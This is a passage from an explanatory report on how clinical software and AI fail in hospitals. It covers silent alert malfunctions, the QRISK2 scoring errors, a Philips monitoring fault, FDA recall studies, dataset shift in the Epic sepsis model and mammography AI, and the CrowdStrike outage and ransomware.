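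In February 2013 Adam Wright, one of the researchers, happened to use this reminder to demonstrate the software. It failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it, and the hospital's team fixed it the next day. Wright and his colleagues then used data from periods when the alert worked to estimate how many reminders should have appeared during the fault, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends. They estimated 33,293, but the software had produced 23,519, about 29% fewer.

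This was a silent failure, and alerts are especially prone to them because for most patients they normally show nothing. A doctor whose patient needed a thyroid test saw the same screen as a doctor whose patient had already had one. By contrast, everyone in front of a screen notices a crash, as in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

Formal risk assessments can underrate this difference. In *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024) rate possible failures in an AI imaging workflow from 1 to 10 for how often they happen, how much harm they do and how hard they are to detect, then multiply the three scores. An unreliable model gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, while a network failure gets 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. These scores are the researchers' own illustrative judgements, not measurements. A detection score of 1 is reasonable for a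 connection that stops working entirely, but the amiodarone connection failed for only some patients and would deserve a score close to 10.

### Four faults at one hospital

After the demonstration, the team graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over time. They investigated four faults in all.

| Alert | What broke | How long it lasted | Estimated effect | Who noticed |
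|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed and the alert did not | 39 months | 9,774 alerts missing | A researcher, by chance |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two unfinished conditions to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | Researchers, from the graphs |
| All reminders | A software upgrade changed how the code handled variables | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users, immediately |
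| Antiplatelet drugs (such as aspirin) for heart disease | A drug-classification service failed after a server restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users, almost immediately |

The lead alert stopped because someone had added two conditions to its rule, on the child's sex and smoking status, without filling in any values. The software treated both as false for every child. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule. No one recorded this change or the removal of the conditions in 2011. The automatic log of edits was also faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

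The errors from the software upgrade were much easier to notice. One healthy two-month-old boy had reminders for a mammogram, a Pap smear and cholesterol screening. In the antiplatelet case, the classification service reported that no drugs belonged to the antiplatelet group, so the alert recommended aspirin or a similar drug for patients already taking one. Doctors could see the existing prescription in the record.

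Clinicians quickly noticed the two faults that added alerts, but nobody is known to have reported the two that removed them. As with the sepsis alert, a clinician has nothing to review when no alert appears. The catch rate is then close to zero unless the clinician remembers the test unprompted, no matter how long the fault lasts.

Users complained about the antiplatelet fault from the start, but the teams responsible needed several weeks to trace it. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of.

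The number of patients affected is unknown, and the team did not measure harm. The same alert can appear several times in one visit, so 176,708 missing lead alerts represent far fewer children. Some of those children probably had the test anyway, since Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing and the alerts for one-, three- and four-year-olds still worked.

An unnecessary alert can also hurt someone if the clinician follows it. Prictor imagines a patient recovering from a heart attack who already takes a drug that blocks both alpha and beta receptors. The software lists such drugs separately from ordinary beta-blockers, so it issues an alert recommending a beta-blocker. The doctor prescribes one, and the patient dies of an overdose. Prictor adapted the scenario from a real case report, and thinks an Australian court would probably find the doctor negligent for not checking the medication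 record, which would have revealed the error.

To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident. The sample came from a professional mailing list, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer. The survey may also have undercounted malfunctions, because respondents could report only those they had discovered.

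### QRISK2 and seven years of plausible numbers

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. British general practitioners (GPs) use it to help decide whether to offer a patient a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The company TPP built the formula into SystmOne, its records software for GPs.

Medical records store diagnoses as codes, and QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets of them. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes were already missing from the calculator before it joined the two, and that translating one set into the other introduced further errors. The formula was sound, but it was applied to incomplete or incorrect patient histories.

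The fault appeared when SystmOne filled in the calculator automatically from the record. A GP who cleared the form and typed in the details by hand would have got the right score, according to NHS England's letter to GPs (reproduced as *In full* in the doctors' magazine Pulse). The public website also gave correct scores, so a simple test that ran some patients through both SystmOne and the website and compared the results would probably have exposed the problem.

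Some of the errors dated from 2009, and TPP identified them in April 2016. It is unclear what first alerted the company. GP leaders said that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months beforehand (Pulse, *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, learned of the fault on 26 April, according to Management in Practice, and wrote to practices on 11 May. It then ordered TPP to disable the tool. By 9 June it had announced that the problem was fixed (MHRA, 2016).

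For most of those seven years, GPs had little reason to suspect anything. A score of 9% looks as believable as one of 11%, but only the second is above the 10% threshold at which British guidance recommends considering a statin. GPs knew their patients' histories and could have recalculated the scores, but doing this for every patient would have defeated the purpose of having the calculator in the records software.

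TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. NHS England expected an average practice to review roughly the same number, so the total may leave out patients whose scores were only slightly wrong. The MHRA considered the overall risk low. Tests suggested that most scores had changed little, and the main danger was to patients whose scores had been moved across a treatment threshold by the error.

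It is hard to establish how many patients that was, even in hindsight. The corrected scores used each patient's current data, so a higher score might reflect the old error or just the patient's increased age. Patients already on statins were even harder to assess. A new score below 10% might mean that they had never needed the drug, or that the drug had lowered their cholesterol and therefore their score.

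Following up the affected patients took much longer than repairing the calculator. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50, funded by TPP, for each affected patient whose record they reviewed. Practices had until 31 October 2017, more than a year after the calculator was working again, to start any treatment the reviews showed was needed.

### A glitch that removed the human

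In the third case, a person was already in the loop, but the software stopped sending that person some of the work. Philips sells a heart-monitoring service in which patients wear a small ECG recorder at home. An algorithm looks for abnormal rhythms in the recording, and a technician reviews the events it finds. The doctor who ordered the monitoring then receives a report, or an urgent notification if an event is serious enough.

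From July 2022 to July 2024, a step called "Secondary Analysis" was switched off in the software that handles these recordings. As a result, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), some events never reached a technician, including some serious enough that the doctor should have been told. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists among these serious events atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat and ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. The algorithm had already identified these episodes, but the software did not pass them on.

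The doctors who ordered the monitoring received reports that looked complete, so they could not tell that an event was missing unless the patient had symptoms or another test detected it. Philips (2025) states that it discovered the fault itself by acting on "post market surveillance signals". It gives no details of these signals, which might include complaints from doctors. The company wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the affected period ended.

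The FDA classed the correction as a recall of the most serious type, although nobody had to return a device. It knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault, but these reports do not establish that an earlier notification would have saved either patient. The FDA gives a quantity of "~130,000" for 41,282 customers, all served by a single copy of the software. It does not specify whether the larger figure counts patients, so the number affected is uncertain.

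Doctors could ask Philips to reprocess the recordings of some or all of their patients, and were responsible for telling any patient whose care might change. Newly discovered urgent events appeared in a summary report on a website instead of going through the usual urgent channels.

The FDA lists the cause as "Use error", while Philips calls it a software configuration issue. Both could be right if someone switched the step off by mistake. It counts as a glitch here because the configuration stopped the service from doing what it was meant to do, and the doctors relying on it had used it correctly. The disagreement affects counts of failures by official cause, because the same fault can be recorded under "software" or "use".

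### What recalls and incident reports can show

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had cleared. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of those events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and 44 involved software or equipment that was slow or stopped working.

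About 43% of the recalls took place within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices that reach the market by the same route, known as 510(k). This route requires a manufacturer to show that a device is similar to one already on sale, but does not require a trial on patients. Devices with no reported clinical validation had higher odds of recall (odds ratio 2.8). This is weak evidence that better testing would catch some faults before use, because companies that skip validation may differ in other ways.

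In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. The link became uncertain once the researchers allowed for other differences. Devices with missing information about such studies had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of recall, with a plausible range from 0.84 to 3.52.

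Ren and colleagues also searched FDA's database of adverse-event reports and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. They found software problems for 38 devices, problems with how people used the device for 31, and unexpected output for 26. A device could be counted in more than one category. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no problem on record in either source, even though both are supposed to give warning of faults.

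None of these figures is a failure rate. A recall records a company's decision to correct something, which may be an overheating part rather than the algorithm. In the study by Ren and colleagues, 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software sold on its own. One recall can also cover anything from a single hospital to the whole country. The 6.3% from Lee and colleagues is the share of products ever recalled, not *e*, the share of outputs that are wrong.

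Adverse-event reports also don't show how many scans a device has analysed or what share of its failures people reported. Manufacturers have to file reports, while health professionals do so voluntarily. Suppose that one device has analysed 2 million scans and prompted 200 reports of failure, while another has analysed 20,000 scans and prompted 20. The first looks ten times worse in the database, but it has a tenth as many reports per scan. If clinicians reported half of the first device's failures and only one in fifty of the second's, because the second fails silently, the true rates would be one failure in 5,000 scans for the first and one in 20 for the second.

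B1 TV, a Romanian broadcaster, relays claims that malfunction reports for TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, rose considerably after its maker added a machine-learning algorithm. In one case a surgeon pierced the base of a patient's skull, and injured patients argue in court that the older version was safer. They may be right, but the rise in reports doesn't prove it, because reports might also have risen if more surgeons were using the system or had become more willing to complain.

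The official record also leaves out much clinical software. The lead alert in Boston was a rule the hospital had written for its own use, so its failure would not appear as a product recall. Hospitals run hundreds of such rules, and most of what is known about their failures comes from researchers who asked about them.

### When glitches arise, and who finds them

The largest of these collections, published in 2018, includes the renamed thyroid test. Wright and colleagues gathered its 68 alert malfunctions from 14 American sites. They interviewed staff at five organisations, surveyed specialists, and searched alert counts and the comments clinicians type when they override an alert.

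Not all 68 are glitches in the strict sense. The researchers counted any alert that did not work "as designed or expected", and in 11 cases the design itself was wrong. For example, an expert who meant to cover all forms of the blood thinner heparin listed only one of them, and the software followed the list. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* uses an even broader definition: any undesired output during a clinician's work, which could include a correct alert that appears at the wrong moment.

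Slightly more than half of the malfunctions, 37, were present from the first day. Many were mistakes in building the rule. For example, an analyst entered 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for a chlamydia screening alert. Another alert was meant for patients who inhale the drug fluticasone but also appeared for those who use it as a nasal spray. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) later described nine faults that involved the way a patient takes a drug, some of which produced false alerts while others suppressed real ones.

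The other 31 alerts worked at first and broke later. Across the whole collection, ten malfunctions began when someone introduced a new code or term and nobody updated the rule. Ten more came from defects in the records software, which almost always surfaced during an upgrade. Seven occurred when staff moved rules from a test computer to the live system, six when values or units changed (for example, from pounds to kilograms), and four when outside services failed. In the earlier survey, 18 of the 29 information officers likewise blamed upgrades, and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields.

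These numbers only partly support the second premise, that some failures escape testing before use. Careful testing could have caught many of the 37 faults present from the start. Testing before installation could not have caught faults that arose later, but Wright and colleagues recommend that hospitals repeat their tests after every upgrade or change of codes.

Clinicians and other users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, or 54%. (Coincidentally, 37 were also present from the first day.) Reviews of alert counts found 17, tests found five and various other routes found four. The remaining five were discovered when someone read the override comments, such as "Patient already received insulin". Clinicians had noticed these faults and recorded them where nobody was looking. If these five count as clinicians' discoveries, the share rises to 62%.

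That is a respectable record, and it is the best evidence in this literature that people who use the software catch glitches. It does not show that clinicians catch 54% or 62% of all glitches, because much of the collection came from asking staff which malfunctions they remembered, which favours the ones users complained about. The researchers also left out most faults that hospitals fixed during testing before launch, so the contribution of testing looks smaller than it was.

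The record also probably understates the share of cases in which alerts were missing. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have, but users were much more likely to notice the first kind. At one hospital, a broken connection to an outside service stopped all advice on whether a scan was appropriate. No alerts appeared for four days, and nobody complained. An automatic monitor caught the fault because the count had dropped from more than 1,000 alerts a day to zero. The same monitor might well have missed the amiodarone fault, in which the alerts dwindled over several years without stopping completely.

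## Failures that appear when patients, equipment or practice change

Software can also begin to fail when its code is intact and every connection works. Dataset shift is a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes incoming data differ from the data a model was built on. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses the term more narrowly, for a mismatch that makes the model perform worse. The broader meaning is more practical for hospitals, which can often see that their data have changed long before they know whether the model has become less accurate.

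### Between a glitch and context blindness

Like many glitches, a dataset shift affects many patients at once, but the software still matches its specification, so there is no faulty code to correct. The hospital has to change the alert threshold, retrain the model on newer data or switch it off.

In dataset shift, as in context blindness, the model lacks a relevant fact, but the fact affects many patients instead of one. A patient's refusal of blood transfusions matters only for that patient, and the doctor can ask about it. When a new virus starts to cause most of a hospital's fevers, a fever means something different for every patient there. Doctors will know about the virus, but they may not know how much weight the model gives to temperature.

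The boundary between dataset shift and glitches is not sharp. Finlayson and colleagues include routine updates to records software among the causes of dataset shift, because an update may change how the system defines a variable. The glitch in the amiodarone reminder had much the same cause.

One way a shift can raise the error rate is by changing what a measurement indicates. Suppose 20 of every 100 feverish patients in a model's training records had bacterial sepsis. If a virus then doubles the number of feverish patients without adding any cases of bacterial sepsis, a feverish patient's chance of having it falls to 10%, but the model still treats it as 20%.

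A model's error rate can also rise when it is used on more patients of a kind it always handled badly. In the hip-fracture test, the model was wrong on three of six images of abnormal bones and on seven of the other 394. At a bone disease clinic where 10% of images showed abnormal bones, those rates would give an overall error rate of about 6.6%, compared with 2.5% in the test.

Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes of these failures into changes in technology, population and setting, and behaviour. Their examples include heart-risk formulas that became less accurate once many patients took statins, and a celebrity's illness that prompts worried people with few or no symptoms to seek care. Documented sepsis cases also rose measurably when payment rules gave American hospitals a financial reason to record them.

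### Patients: the Epic sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals use records software made by Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. The original version was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a risk. Epic built it with records from three health organisations, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

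*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine, which was not among the three health systems whose data was used to develop it. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

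Many of the correct alerts were also of little use because doctors had already acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays in total, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap came from how the model was tested rather than from differences between Michigan's patients and those in Epic's data. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. Singh adds that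 Epic's own analysis was not wrong, since the two groups had defined the problem differently.

Comparisons between hospitals are better evidence that a model's performance depends on the patients. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, researchers applied the model to more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

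The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the patients within each hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after the pandemic began. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had 35% fewer patients. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. Nurses at Michigan Medicine said they could not keep up, and in April 2020 the hospital's AI committee temporarily switched off the alerts.

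Alerts can increase without a model making more mistakes. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh notes that the remaining patients were sicker than planned-surgery patients, so a working model should have flagged more of them. Finlayson and colleagues, who include Singh, attribute the Michigan shutdown to dataset shift, because COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

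Both explanations may be right. Earlier research found that the model distinguished patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, even though the number of alerts differed greatly. A threshold of 6 could have gone from barely tolerable in 2019 to unworkable in 2020 even if the model still ranked patients just as well, much as the hip-fracture model's threshold failed at Stanford.

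### Practice: scores that followed the doctors' orders

A model can also depend on what clinicians do. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes them, the order enters the record and can raise the score. The model then seems to predict a diagnosis that the doctor has already made, a problem known as label leakage.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, moving the cut-off earlier each time and ignoring any scores after it. Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

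| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. Before those orders, the model predicted sepsis no better than chance.

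Some of that fall occurs simply because less information is available about a patient early in a stay. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded its scores from after treatment began. Predicting sepsis that early is evidently hard for any model of this kind, and that difficulty may account for more than half of the Epic model's drop from 0.62 to 0.47.

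A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the model in other workflows had published evidence that it helped patients. This is compatible with the Michigan result, because a doctor who has ordered a lactate test may still be undecided about antibiotics, and an alert at that point could prompt a decision. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

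Leakage weakens the case for a human check because a clinician may take a high score as a second opinion when part of it comes from the clinician's own orders. Leakage also leaves the model vulnerable to changes in practice. If a hospital began to give antibiotics earlier or more freely, scores could rise in patients who were no sicker than before. Kamran and colleagues did not observe such a change in practice.

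Practice also affects whether a model gets usable data. When Google tried its program for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics, nurses often had to photograph patients' eyes in rooms that were not dark enough. The program rejected poor photographs, and those patients needed a specialist's examination instead. A nurse can see that a photograph has been rejected, but not that a sepsis score is slightly too high. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Thai case and the Epic model to examine who is responsible for validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI once it is in use.

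### The rebuilt sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It replaces the original's single formula with many decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by earlier trees. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and failing organs. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

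Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems after each had tuned the updated sepsis model to its own patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
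|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. It also largely passed the test that the original had failed at Michigan. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

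The comparison may slightly overstate the model's performance. Its alerts were live and could have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the sepsis definition. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

The differences between sites are harder to dismiss. If a hospital in Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and clinicians would see no sign of the mistake on their screens. The model did worse at the two sites made up only of large specialist centres, where patients have more complex conditions and more of them develop sepsis after admission.

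The last row of the table shows the effect of local practice. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and hospitals differ in how quickly they take and process blood. The study excluded patients who met the sepsis definition in that hour before they had a blood count. At Michigan, these patients were almost a third of all sepsis cases, and the AUC of 0.82 does not include them. The model had no reliable score for any of them before sepsis began.

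A study at Tufts Medicine in Boston shows how much the assessment of a sepsis prediction model depends on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 hospital stays during which the model's new version ran without showing clinicians its scores. Tufts had not tuned it to local patients.

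Tuttle and colleagues first gave each stay a single score. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. This common method gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. They then checked hour by hour whether the recent scores correctly predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and false alerts rose to about 24 for every true one.

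The per-stay method does not count false alerts that a patient with sepsis set off days earlier. Its results also look better because most patients without sepsis have short stays, which leave less time for a false alarm. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences, although its results depend on the time windows researchers choose. Wong, Currey and colleagues also assessed individual scores and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. They averaged the results differently, and their hospitals had tuned the model, so the two results are not directly comparable.

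Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53. Many patients who later developed sepsis had triggered a false alert earlier, so the mute silenced the useful alert that followed. A sensible local rule can remove much of a model's value even if the model and patients stay the same.

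The rebuilt model is an improvement, but its results don't carry over reliably from one hospital to the next. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's other prediction tools were generally less accurate in outside tests than Epic had reported, and that their accuracy varied widely.

### Equipment: an upgrade to mammography machines

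In breast screening, recalling a woman means inviting her back for more tests. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Several companies hope to replace one of the readers with software.

In 2023 researchers in Aberdeen published a test of one such program, called Mia, on 55,916 past screening examinations. The regional service had used five X-ray machines of the same make and model. Mia's developers had trained it on several manufacturers' machines, including an older model from the same company, but had not evaluated it on the model the service used.

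At its standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Its AUC was 0.95, so it still ranked the mammograms well. The developer then used about 16,000 of the examinations to set a threshold for Aberdeen, which revealed another problem.

Four of the machines had received a software upgrade during the study period, each on a different date. On all four, the share of women whom Mia would have recalled jumped at the upgrade. With the new local threshold, the monthly share was 8–13% before the upgrades and 24–39% after them. Mia itself had not changed. A change in the women who came for screening is an unlikely explanation, because each machine's figures jumped at its own upgrade.

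The upgrade had no such effect on human readers. The first reader's monthly recall rate stayed between about 3% and 8%, and that reader found 85% of the cancers before the upgrade and 88% after it. A radiologist looking at a mammogram from an upgraded machine would therefore have had no reason to suspect that the software would make errors on it.

The researchers solved the problem by giving Mia a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. Its overall recall rate fell to 13.0%, and it would have caught 91% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 86% for the first reader, who recalled far fewer women. The study tested one program in one region, and the results did not affect any woman's care. But a small clinic would struggle to make the same correction, because it took thousands of examinations with known outcomes.

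### A threshold from 2016 in the London of 2023

A larger British study found a similar result with a different program. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography software on the past examinations of 115,973 women. The software found 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and gave slightly more false alarms. Both percentages are low because the researchers also counted cancers detected up to 39 months later.

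They then ran the software on 9,266 new cases at 12 screening sites in London, without showing staff its results. After about two weeks, the team compared its recall rates with those of the first human reader, decided the software's were too high, and raised the threshold.

| Share of women recalled | Software | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
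| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The team had wanted the software's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the human reader's. The new threshold achieved this at one service but not the other. As in Aberdeen, the software had not become worse at ranking mammograms, and its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and new data.

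The original threshold came from examinations carried out around 2016, and newer machines had since come into use. In the retrospective data, the software recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those examined on an older one. Human readers had also begun recalling a smaller share of women, especially at one service, and cancer was more common in the second part of the trial than in the first. Kelly and colleagues could not separate these causes because the changes in equipment, practice and patients had happened together, as they probably do in most hospitals.

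The silent trial also shows how little a hospital can learn quickly. Recall rates varied widely from week to week, which makes a gradual change hard to spot. The trial included only 73 cancers found by screening, too few to show whether the software had begun to miss more cancers. The team had to rely on recall rates, which are available immediately but don't distinguish a useful recall from a false alarm.

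Mammography software can also do well in routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists chose whether to use an AI system and used it for 260,739 of the women. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, and recalled a slightly smaller share of women when they used it.

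This was not a randomised trial, and the choice to use the software may have been related to the patient or the radiologist. The radiologists also read the images themselves, so they may have dismissed some of the software's false alarms. That would support human checking, but it does not show that the radiologists would have noticed a shift. An average over 12 sites could also hide a problem at one of them.

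### What is visible in one patient and what is visible in totals

The most common of several conditions that recur in these studies is a threshold chosen at another time or place. It appeared in Aberdeen and London, in the varying sepsis scores, and earlier in the hip-fracture images from Stanford. The AUC did not reveal this problem in the mammography studies either.

| Condition | What a clinician with one patient could see | What totals could show |
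|---|---|---|
| A threshold from another place or period | Almost nothing, because a needless alert looks like any other | Far more or fewer alerts than expected |
| An upgraded machine | Nothing, if the image looks normal | A sudden change at the date of the upgrade |
| Patients unlike those in the training data | Sometimes, if the patient is unusual for that clinic | Lower accuracy in one group, once diagnoses are known |
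| Missing or poor input | Often, if the software rejects the image or shows that a result is missing | The share of patients without a usable score |
| Scores that reflect clinicians' own orders | That treatment has already begun, but not how far this raised the score | Accuracy that falls when researchers exclude later scores |

Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report anything that may have changed, such as a new form in the records system or a patient from a population their service rarely sees. Clinicians are well placed to notice these things, and engineers may not hear about them otherwise. It is also more realistic to ask clinicians for such reports than to ask them to judge whether a shift has made a particular score wrong.

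The nurses at Michigan detected a shift through their workload. They could not have detected it from one more false alert, because about seven in eight alerts were already false before the pandemic. If the share of correct alerts had halved from 12% to 6% while the number of alerts stayed the same, a nurse who answered 20 alerts would expect two or three real cases before the change and about one after it. A difference that small often arises by chance. Someone who could see the results of 2,000 alerts would expect real cases to fall from about 240 to 120, which is hard to miss.

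The direction of a shift also matters. In Michigan, Aberdeen and London the software flagged too many people, which soon becomes obvious to staff who handle the alerts. At Stanford the scores moved the other way and the model missed fractures. A radiologist who reads every X-ray can still find these, but if staff examine only flagged patients, those the model misses may go undiagnosed until they have symptoms, which in breast screening can take years.

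## Malware and tampering

An attack can shut down a clinical algorithm, usually along with many of the hospital's other computers, or leave it running with false output. A hospital that treats patients well without the software may still be bad at noticing a falsified result.

Most of the attacks that stop hospital systems use ransomware, malware that locks an organisation out of its own files or computers until it pays. The attackers often steal patient records as well. Theft can harm people, but it doesn't change the algorithm's output, so a clinician who checks outputs has nothing to correct.

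### An outage that looked like an attack

On 18 and 19 July 2024, computers failed at hospitals, banks and airlines around the world because of a faulty update to Falcon Sensor, a CrowdStrike security program that works much like antivirus software. Healthcare Brew's *hospital services shut down following crowdstrike outage* (2024) reported CrowdStrike's statement that the failure was not a cyberattack. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled all non-urgent surgery.

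The outage was therefore a glitch. Nobody had set out to do harm, and hospitals had installed the program to keep malware out.

A study in JAMA Network Open later estimated that the outage interrupted digital services at at least 759 American hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The researchers found 1,098 disrupted services and classed 239 as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research. These figures don't measure how many patients were harmed.

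For a nurse in front of a blank screen, it made little difference whether the cause was an attacker or a bad update. What staff have to do depends mainly on the effect, and either cause can produce either effect:

| | The system stops | The system gives false output |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The CrowdStrike outage | Seven years of wrong QRISK2 scores |
| Attack | Ransomware | An altered scan |

The cause matters more to the people who have to restore the system. After a faulty update, engineers can start repairs once they find the fault, but after an attack they also have to find out what else the intruder reached. *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that when ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center in February 2026, the centre took down all its IT systems as a precaution and planned a risk assessment before restoring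 any of them. Shutting everything down widens the outage but lowers the risk of relying on systems that an attacker may still control.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

A few weeks without computers would not necessarily kill patients. Hospitals sometimes give treatment that does no good, so doing less might be harmless. Attacks also vary in severity. The most detailed evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). An earlier working paper of the same title, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, explains the study's design.

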